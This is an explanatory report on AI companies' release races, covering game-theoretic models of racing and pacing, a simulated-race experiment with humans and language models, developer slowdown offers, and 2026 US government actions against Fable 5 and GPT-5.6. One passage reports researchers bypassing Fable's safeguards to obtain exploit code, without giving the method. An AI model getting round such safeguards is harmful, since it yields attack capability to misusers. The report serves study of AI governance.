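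### Waiting to learn from a rival

Choi and colleagues also include a reason for a company to wait for its rival. If the two companies build their models in similar ways, one company's release shows the other whether its own model is likely to be safe. The second company can let the first take the risk before deciding whether to release.

In the two-firm version of the model, each firm can release immediately or test for one period first, and can withdraw a product that is unsafe. If both release at the same time, they split the market and each bears half of any liability. If only one releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

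#### When both firms release too soon

In an invented example with two firms, a safe product earns $1 billion per period and an unsafe one costs its maker $1 billion in liability. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and the correlation between the firms' risks is 0.5. One period of testing would show for certain whether a product is safe. A firm that releases early and alone expects to lose $100 million in the first period. If both release early, each expects to lose $50 million.

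A firm weighs this loss against the extra market share it would keep in the second period. That share is valuable only if both products prove safe, and the probability of that is about 33%.

| Share the first firm keeps | Expected gain from being first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $33 million | Both wait |
| 75% | $82 million | Both wait or both release early |
| 90% | $130 million | Both release early |

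At 90%, the gain exceeds the loss whatever the rival does. Both firms release early, neither ends up first, and both would have made more money by waiting. At 75%, each firm's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to wait, it weighs a gain of $82 million against a loss of $100 million and waits too. If it expects the rival to release early, the loss is only $50 million, so it also releases early. Choi and colleagues attribute this early release to fear of missing out. Even a rumour of a rival's launch could therefore bring a release forward.

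#### When neither firm wants to go first

Now suppose the two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance of being unsafe. Testing catches only three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first firm to release keeps only 60% of the market. If one firm released early, it would be $29 million worse off than if both waited. Its rival would be $91 million better off, because it would learn from that release whether its own product was safe. Together they would gain about $63 million, but neither wants to go first, so both wait.

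Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because the firms enter less than would maximize their joint profit. The firms' reluctance to go first can still protect the public. If an accident would do enough harm to others, and the two periods count about equally, society is best off when neither firm releases early.

#### What decides which effect wins

The larger the advantage from being first, the stronger the reason to race rather than wait. If a company can learn more from its own tests than from a rival's experience, it gains little information by letting the rival go first, and the rival's release makes it more eager to release too. Waiting becomes more attractive if the company's tests are poor and the two models are very similar.

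Similarity between models can also make a race worse. When two models are alike, it is more likely that both are safe, which makes reaching customers first more valuable.

The effect of competition depends on how likely a product is to be unsafe. Choi and colleagues analyse a version of their model in which liability equals the profit from a safe product and the two periods count equally. When the chance that a product is unsafe is just above 50%, the firms race to release. As that chance rises, they wait too long instead. Between two-thirds and about 73%, increasing the value of being first does not bring the races back. Above about 73%, neither firm releases early, with or without competition.

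The analysis applies only to products so risky that an immediate release would lose money on average. If an immediate release is profitable despite the liability, both firms release immediately, whether they compete or coordinate. Most frontier models so far have probably been profitable in this sense, because their developers expected to be liable for little of any harm. For such models, low liability explains an early release better than competition does.

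### When a disaster would hit everyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a company can't be expected to avoid causing a disaster just because it would suffer from it, if its rival would suffer just as much.

Tan models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has a 90% chance of going well, in which case the first country wins the entire prize. Otherwise, both countries lose $1,000 billion. Each country's expected loss from disaster is $100 billion whichever one deploys, so that loss doesn't affect a country's choice between deploying first and letting its rival do so.

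A country therefore prefers to lead once the prize is worth more than about $11 billion, because a 90% chance of winning that much covers the $10 billion cost. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds $122 billion, because it must also cover the expected damage from a disaster. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Doubling the damage raises the upper figure to $233 billion and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the region instead of deterring the race.

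The losses cancel only because Tan assumes the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If one country's restraint led the other to hold back, or gave it time to make its system safer, waiting would reduce the danger and the size of the disaster would matter again.

A competitor that believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to release first. If a country thinks its own chance of success is 92% and its rival's is 90%, it expects to save $20 billion in disaster losses by going first. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would go first even if the prize were worthless. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is a milder version of this reasoning. The reasoning may be sound for a developer that really is safer, but every developer can believe that it is the safer one.

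In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it. Two firms advance the technology, and each decides when to stop for good. The hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever, rises with the leading firm's progress. A firm that stops can keep selling what it has already built.

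A race between two firms has a limit if each sees immediately when the other stops. Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still, but carry a 1% chance of disaster. The firm may continue, but both firms will have stopped by the time the monthly gain falls to 1%. The leader also goes at least as far as a firm without a rival would. Fudenberg and Koh find that these upper and lower limits are close together in several versions of the model, so competition need not carry the technology much further than a single firm would.

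That reassuring result depends on each firm seeing quickly that its rival has stopped. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster. Armstrong and colleagues found that information raised the risk, but they studied information about a rival's strength in a race where each team chooses once. Knowing that a rival has stopped helps because a firm can respond by stopping too.

### How many firms, and with how much computing power

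The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that models how the number of firms affects safety. In the model, firms racing to AGI divide their resources between speed and safety, and they believe being first is enormously valuable. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes a disaster more likely. As in Tan's model, firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hit them anyway.

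Limits on computing power have a less predictable effect. A firm with fewer chips moves more slowly, which could make it safer, but it also has less to spend on safety. When there are only a few firms, giving them more resources can make the race safer. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A limit on chips that left the number of firms unchanged might therefore do little good and could do harm.

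The release-timing preprint also finds that adding firms makes the race worse. In its example, the followers share the 30% of the market that the first firm does not take. With four firms, each follower gets only 10%, so going second is much less attractive and the first release moves forward from 0.38 to 0.11.

Publishing a model's weights could change these incentives. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open models because cheap alternatives make it less valuable to be first. The preprint agrees that open models have this effect, but argues that a leader who expects one will hurry to earn what it can beforehand. Both could be right, since the prospect of an open model may speed up one release and its arrival may then slow the next.

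### How well the assumptions fit the industry

Ordinary AI releases don't have a single winner, unlike the competitions modelled by Tan and by Armstrong and colleagues. The lead changes often, and a company that releases second can still do very well. Anthropic let OpenAI launch a chatbot first and still became a leading developer.

Being first can still bring a lasting advantage. Choi and colleagues note that users' data can improve the next model, and that switching is harder for customers once an AI agent has learned their habits. They add that a company with better internal models can build their successors faster. But a company gets this last benefit from using a model internally, so it is a reason to hurry training and internal deployment more than general release. A single-winner model of competition may suit a future race to automate AI research better than the race to launch the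 next chatbot.

Most models of the race also treat it as one decision, or two at most, but the leading developers release several AI models a year and can respond to what the others did last time. Responding to each other repeatedly gives them some chance of holding back together, which a single decision rules out.

The assumption that everyone shares the catastrophe fits human extinction but fits the incidents of 2026 poorly. OpenAI had to pause some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, while its rivals lost no training time as a result. A company that bears more of the damage than its rivals has a reason to be careful even in a race. If one company's accident brings new rules for the whole industry, its rivals share some of the damage, but the company that caused the accident would probably still suffer most.

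Finally, these models assume that firms know how likely a disaster is, or at least how the risk depends on their choices. Real developers have to estimate the risk, and their estimates differ. The company with the lowest estimate has the least reason to wait, so it may release first whether or not its estimate is accurate. Competition can then lead to a reckless release even if every company is trying to be careful.

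Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for harm before release, which fits recent events better than a model in which harm begins at release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so postponing a launch would not have prevented it.

The release models also mostly let firms choose only between releasing and waiting, although a developer can release a restricted version. The preprint adds this option in an extension, which predicts that companies will shorten the restricted stage when being first is more valuable. The months of limited access to Mythos don't fit this prediction, but one case doesn't refute it.

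### Checking the predictions against release dates

The preprint makes several testable predictions. Major releases should cluster together, and the gaps between them should shrink as more companies reach the frontier. A company with a small improvement should release it sooner than one with a large improvement, and the entry of a new competitor should make existing ones release faster. The preprint gives examples that support some of these predictions but leaves statistical tests to later research. Choi and colleagues support their assumptions with facts about the industry but do not test their predictions against release dates.

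The examples are weak evidence. The preprint's best example of clustering is four models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that it says came out "within six days" in November 2025, but the dates it gives run from 12 to 24 November. Companies might also release models close together because they received new chips at about the same time or wanted to launch before the end of the year. And under the preprint's own payoffs, a firm that has lost the chance to be first does better by waiting, so the payoffs don't imply clustering.

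The preprint also notes that 29 months passed between the releases of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but only four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released GPT-3.5, and the safety work on GPT-4 was long, so the four-month gap does not by itself show that competition hurried the release.

A better test would compare the time from the end of training to general release with the distance to the nearest rival at that moment. If competition shortens safety work, that time should be shorter when the nearest rival is closer. Researchers would also have to allow for faster, automated testing. The main obstacle is that developers rarely publish when training ended.

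Release dates could also help separate preemption from waiting to learn. A company that fears being second should release just before it expects a rival to, while one that wants to learn from the rival should wait until the rival's model has proved safe. Only what a company does before the rival's release can distinguish the two, because a later release could fit either. After ChatGPT, for example, Google had more to lose by waiting, but it had also seen that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes.

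The same distinction helps in forecasting a single release. When a rival is about to launch and customers will be hard to win back, a forecaster should expect an earlier date. Once the rival has launched, the company can no longer be first but may still hurry to stop losing customers. If the rival's model then causes a serious accident, a company with a similar model has good reason to wait.

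## Whether rivals can hold back together

A developer that waits alone may lose customers and position to rivals that don't. If the rivals wait too, it keeps its position, so it loses less from a week's delay (a lower K). Several developers might therefore each be willing to wait, but only if the others do. Whether they would all wait depends on how they respond to one another over time.

### Two firms that can change speed

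In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could never start again. In the new model, each firm can choose any speed from zero to full at every moment, so it can pause and later resume.

The risk depends on a safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capability can rise at full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rate stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

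| Symbol | Meaning | Value in an invented example |
|---|---|---|
| g | Speed of the safety threshold, as a share of a firm's full speed | 0.5 |
| α | Growth in a firm's profit from its own progress at full speed | 40% a year |
| β | Loss of profit growth from its rival's progress at full speed | 20% a year |
| r | Rate at which the firms discount future profit | 30% a year |
| λ | Effective hazard, the yearly risk of disaster if both firms race | Varies |

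A firm races when it develops at full speed and paces when it develops at speed g, which keeps it level with the threshold. Because the risk in a race may rise over time, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant yearly rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to the firms.

Suppose both firms start level with the threshold. If both race, each firm's profit grows by α − β, or 20% a year, until a disaster. If both pace, profit grows half as fast, at 10% a year, but there is no disaster. For each dollar of current yearly profit, the two choices are worth

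pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

The hazard acts like an extra discount rate, because each year brings some chance that profits end. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In the example, racing adds ten percentage points to yearly growth, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than ten points to yearly risk.

### When racing and pacing are both equilibria

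This comparison shows which of the two the firms would choose if they could decide together, but not what each will do when it decides alone. Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the threshold, and they find three regions.

Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Either firm could switch from pacing to racing and earn at least as much as in a joint race, whatever its rival did.

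Racing and pacing are both equilibria between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which is 10% to 20% a year in the example. The firms can therefore sustain pacing exactly when it leaves both firms better off, but even then they may still race.

Pacing is still an equilibrium above (1 − g)α, but racing at all times is not, because a firm that is ahead would gain by keeping to the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

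The table applies these results to the example, assuming the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The last column shows the longest that firms would pause to let safety catch up if they were level with each other but already above the threshold.

| Hazard if both race | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibria | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing | None |
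| 12% a year | 4.5 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 5 months |
| 15% a year | 4.0 | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 12 months |
| 25% a year | 2.9 | 5.0 | Pacing | 24 months |

Both outcomes are possible in the middle region because a firm loses less growth by slowing down when its rival slows down too. A firm that halves its speed gives up 20 percentage points of growth from its own progress. If its rival also slows, the firm regains ten of those points because the rival takes less of its business. At a hazard of 15%, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival does the same.

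Slowing down alone may not reduce the risk. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's progress, so if two firms are level and only one slows down, the other still crosses the threshold. A firm with a lead can extend the safe period by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead waits for a rival that never slows down, then resumes racing. It earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

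The firms can keep each other pacing by threatening that if either speeds up, both will race forever. The threat is credible in the middle region because racing is also an equilibrium there. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a more forgiving arrangement, in which a firm that is behind races until it catches up while the leader waits, and then both pace.

Under the forgiving arrangement, a rival that is catching up behaves like one that has no intention of slowing down. Google's releases in the autumn of 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI held models back, fit either description. They would be evidence that Google did not intend to slow down only if it kept going at full speed after catching up.

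As the longest pauses in the table show, an agreement to slow down is easier to sustain before capabilities have gone far past what safety work can handle. At a hazard of 15%, firms race if safety needs more than 12 months to catch up, because they would lose too much growth and face too much risk while waiting.

Faster safety research also helps the firms hold back. If the threshold moved at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the firms would give up less growth by pacing, and the boundaries of the middle region would fall from 10% and 20% to 4% and 8%. When the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, firms that care more about future profit are more willing to pace.

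However, cooperation between the firms does not always protect the public. Fudenberg and Koh show that under some conditions, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each firm accepts the other's risky turn because its own turn will follow.

#### How far the model applies

The hazards in the table are high, given that they cover only disasters that would end both firms' profits forever. Nothing in 2026 came close to that. If the firms in the example put this risk at 2% a year, they would race. That risk could still be far too high for society, because most of the harm would fall on others. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint becomes easier if the firms care about any of that harm.

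The firms in the model also agree on where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it, but real developers disagree about both. A company that thinks the threshold is higher than its rival does could develop at full speed and believe it was still pacing, while the rival saw a breach and began to race.

### What each firm can see

Restraint also depends on how soon each firm finds out that the other has sped up. In an extension of the model, each firm deploys its progress after a fixed lag, and its rival can't see that progress until then. A firm that races in secret can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead once both are racing.

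Below the middle region, joint pacing fails however short the lag, and above it, pacing can last however long the lag. Within the region, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the limit is about six months at a hazard of 11%, 13 months at 12% and just over three years at 15%. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the benefit of pacing is small.

Developers have recently used some models internally for months before release. Those periods are shorter than most of these limits, but the limits come from invented numbers and would be shorter if being ahead were more valuable. The extension also assumes that a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so a hidden model can do harm before rivals know it exists.

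Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company could shorten the lag. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluators saw.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. But when each team already knew its own capability, as AI developers do, making every team's capability public lowered the risk if the teams were moderately hostile and made no difference if they were completely hostile.

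An agreement to share information would be more useful if it also covered how fast each company is developing its models, because companies could then see whether their rivals were keeping a promise to slow down.

### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people respond to a rival. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

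Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

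At the end of the race, only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The table compares what two players could expect to earn with how people actually played. The expected earnings follow from the rules, assuming a race of average length.

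| Maximum risk of setback | Each earns if both always choose Safe | Each earns if both always choose Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56.4% |

At the two higher levels of risk, both players would have done far better if both had always chosen Safe, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. Restraint was hard to sustain under these rules because, in a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once. Even at a maximum risk of 60%, a single Unsafe round carried only about a 7% risk of a setback.

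#### Risk, imitation and falling behind

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices. They found no evidence for either prediction. People chose Unsafe more often at 10% than at the higher levels, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically clear once they allowed for nationality and other characteristics.

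The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent choosing Unsafe in the previous round. This multiplied the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. Part of the effect may reflect pairs in which both players were aggressive from the start. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third for a player who had just chosen Safe, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

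The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). The effect was not statistically significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

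Domingos and Han looked for the effects of imitation and falling behind only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test both. The stakes were also small, and the setback harmed only the player who took the risk. Imitation matters most here, and it is still plausible that a developer that sees a rival cut corners becomes more likely to do the same. The threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model also requires this response.

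#### A model of how strategies spread

Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, which extends earlier work by Han and colleagues on idealised AI races. Players in a large population occasionally compare their earnings with someone else's and may copy that person's strategy. The model includes four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

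*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions from a reconstruction of this model when players nearly always copy a strategy that earns more. Players are predicted to choose Unsafe 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and only 2% when it is 90%. At 60%, the most common strategy is to choose Unsafe first and then copy the opponent. Two players who both do this never choose Safe, which is discouraging for voluntary restraint.

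Real people did not change their behaviour nearly so sharply. The model fits them best when copying is almost random, so that a player who compares their strategy with one earning 20 units more has only a 55% chance of adopting it. The model can therefore show which strategies might spread under pressure, but it is little help in predicting the exact level of risk at which companies would begin to hold back.

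Han and colleagues also calculated payoffs for races with more companies. The companies split a fixed reward each round, but Safe development costs each of them the same amount however many there are. With the values used in the experiment, if every company chooses Safe, each earns one unit per round in a race of two and nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 units in a race of five. Adding companies therefore makes restraint less profitable, as well as making agreement harder to reach.

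#### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time.

Several of the models kept repeating a few patterns of play, while people used all 11 of the common patterns the researchers identified. Every Claude Opus 5 game followed one of just two patterns, and in each of these both players began by choosing Safe. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost as often as people did, but it played very differently from them, and about half of its games fitted none of the 11 patterns.

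The models may not have understood the race. In a separate check, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. It also chose Unsafe more often when the researchers gave it the correct arithmetic for each round. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for company executives in simulated races, but they don't show whether a model would be safe or reckless in real use.

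### What developers have offered one another

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026). According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company offered to slow down if the leading developers took part and there was a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

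These are close to the conditions under which pacing works in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Anthropic gave few details, and the offer did not commit it to do anything in the meantime. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not consider it a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic later delayed pretraining, which is evidence against the claim about full speed but not against the suspicion that the company would rather be first.

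Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He had become convinced that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His plan had three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
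2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that companies should also start setting standards together without waiting for laws. But he acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He was probably thinking of competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals.

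Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed frontier development needs to be paced and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Altman promised the first step and supported the general aim, but Musk made no commitments.

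Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also voiced support for a slowdown, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Logan Kilpatrick of Google, quoted by Freedom Bunker, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors. That was one of the two developments that had persuaded Amodei to call for a slower pace. Google nevertheless went on to release four frontier models that autumn.

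#### If China does not slow down

Amodei's plan also depends on countries outside the agreement. He argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports limits on exports of advanced chips to China.

A lead gives US companies some time to slow down without being overtaken. Chinese models have recently trailed US ones by about seven months on average. If US developers halved their speed while Chinese developers kept their pace, the Chinese would catch up in about 14 months. It could take longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from the outputs of US models and would have less to copy. Meanwhile, US developers would make seven months' worth of progress, so they would gain only about seven extra months for safety work. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which is more than the lead alone would provide.

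### The race to the top

Amodei argues that developers can also improve one another's behaviour without an agreement, through what he calls a "race to the top". One company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals adopt it because they want the same recruits, customers and press coverage.

In his second essay, Amodei describes how this works in hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a safety measure can make up for some of the developer's sacrifice by attracting recruits. In the rule for waiting another week, this benefit would add to Q, the value of the week's work to the developer.

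Amodei acknowledges that a company has the most influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He maintains that the race to the top still works when the company is behind, though less powerfully.

Mowshowitz uses that concession against him, arguing that a company has less reason to race for first place if it can lead on safety from second. He also objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade-off if even the best company's safety is inadequate. He likes the effect on hiring, but cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

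Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic would slow down too little. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the only safe choice is to stop. In September, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. He revised that to 85 after reading that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach dangerous capabilities, as he supposes it might, the waits would total 12 weeks.

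Häggström's objection would apply even if every developer copied Anthropic, because the race to the top can spread a practice without making it sufficient. His comparison is less fair to the essay as a whole, because Amodei presents the 14-day wait as a first small step and wants the law to require a much longer wait.

The record so far suggests that practices spread more easily when they require little sacrifice. Within a day, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on admitting evaluators. No rival is known to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, although only a few days had passed by early December. OpenAI also paused training in August and September, but in response to its own incidents. This pattern fits both Amodei's mechanism and his critics' doubts. Good publicity may be enough reason to admit a few evaluators, but it is unlikely to make up for losing a several-month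 lead.

### Which promises depend on rivals

The table separates what developers have promised to do regardless of their rivals from what they would do only with others.

| Developer and offer | Depends on rivals? | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June: joint slowdown or pause | Yes; leading developers must join and prove that they have slowed | Nothing until others agree |
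| Anthropic, September: outside evaluators | No | Some secrecy and staff time |
| OpenAI, September: outside evaluators | No condition stated, but made in reply to Anthropic | Some secrecy and staff time |
| Anthropic, September: common limits on the rate of progress | Yes; other companies must agree, probably with government help | Nothing until others agree |
| Anthropic, November: later pretraining | No | At least six weeks' delay to one training run |
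| Anthropic, November: 14-day wait | No, but only an experiment | Some research speed |
| OpenAI, November: a limit on superintelligence | Not specified | Unclear without a number or a date |

Only the delay to pretraining is both unconditional and clearly expensive. Even there, Anthropic chose the length and decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. In one other promise that does not mention rivals, Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic would again be the judge, with a great deal of money at stake.

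The competitor clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks let each company do less because of its rivals. Under the June and September offers, by contrast, the company would do more if its rivals did.

A firm that offers to slow down only if its rival does too may be sincere. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses by slowing down alone but gains if its rival also slows down, so an honest firm would make this offer. The condition can also help sustain an agreement, because each firm knows that the other will speed up if it does.

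A conditional offer to slow down works only if each company can tell whether the other has met the condition. Anthropic has not said which companies would have to join a slowdown, how much they would have to slow down, or what would count as proof. OpenAI has not put a number on its proposed limit. A rival that wanted to accept either offer would not know what it had to do, and neither company could later show that the other had broken its word.

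## Pressure from governments, staff and the public

A government can forbid a release. It can also raise the developer's loss from an accident (L) through fines and liability, or reduce the developer's loss from waiting (K) by making rivals wait too. A government that rewards speed raises K. Staff and the public can't forbid a release, so they have to make the company lose more by releasing or persuade a government to act.

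### How the US government took two models offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

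The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that export law allows this use of the letter. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but it applied the order to foreigners from every country. People who use a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department could reply that foreign developers can still copy a model's abilities through distillation. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

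The letter gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reported that the company argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. Most of the public detail about the flaw comes from Anthropic, which had a motive to downplay it.

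The department eased its order on 26 June, letting a list of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Users got Fable back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless requests more often.

Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company would work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The order plainly led to the new filter, but it only partly explains the promise of access, since Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years.

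Telling officials of its plans before the launch had not protected Anthropic, although they had raised no objection, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The Decoder suspects that a quarrel with the Pentagon played a part. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk.

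OpenAI was affected within two weeks. On 26 June, it postponed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of partners. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. He publicly objected to "the government picking the customers", The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reported. Because OpenAI gave the request as its reason at the time, the evidence that outside pressure caused this delay is stronger than for almost any other.

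### Thirty days of voluntary review

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that relied on developers' cooperation. It invites them to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. The law firm Skadden nevertheless advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their launch plans, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

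Whether a developer should wait for a government review depends partly on how likely it thinks a shutdown is if it doesn't wait. Suppose a day offline is as bad for the developer as a day of delay. Waiting a week to avoid a 19-day shutdown is then worthwhile only if the chance of the shutdown is above 37% (7 divided by 19), and waiting 30 days would not be worthwhile even if the shutdown were certain. But the government can test a model while the developer is still testing it, so the review may add much less than 30 days. A shutdown could also last longer than Anthropic's did, and it disrupts customers who already rely on the model.

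The administration has mostly wanted companies to move faster. In the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump credits the country's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) reports that he worried the order could hinder competition with China. The May draft had allowed for up to 90 days of government access.

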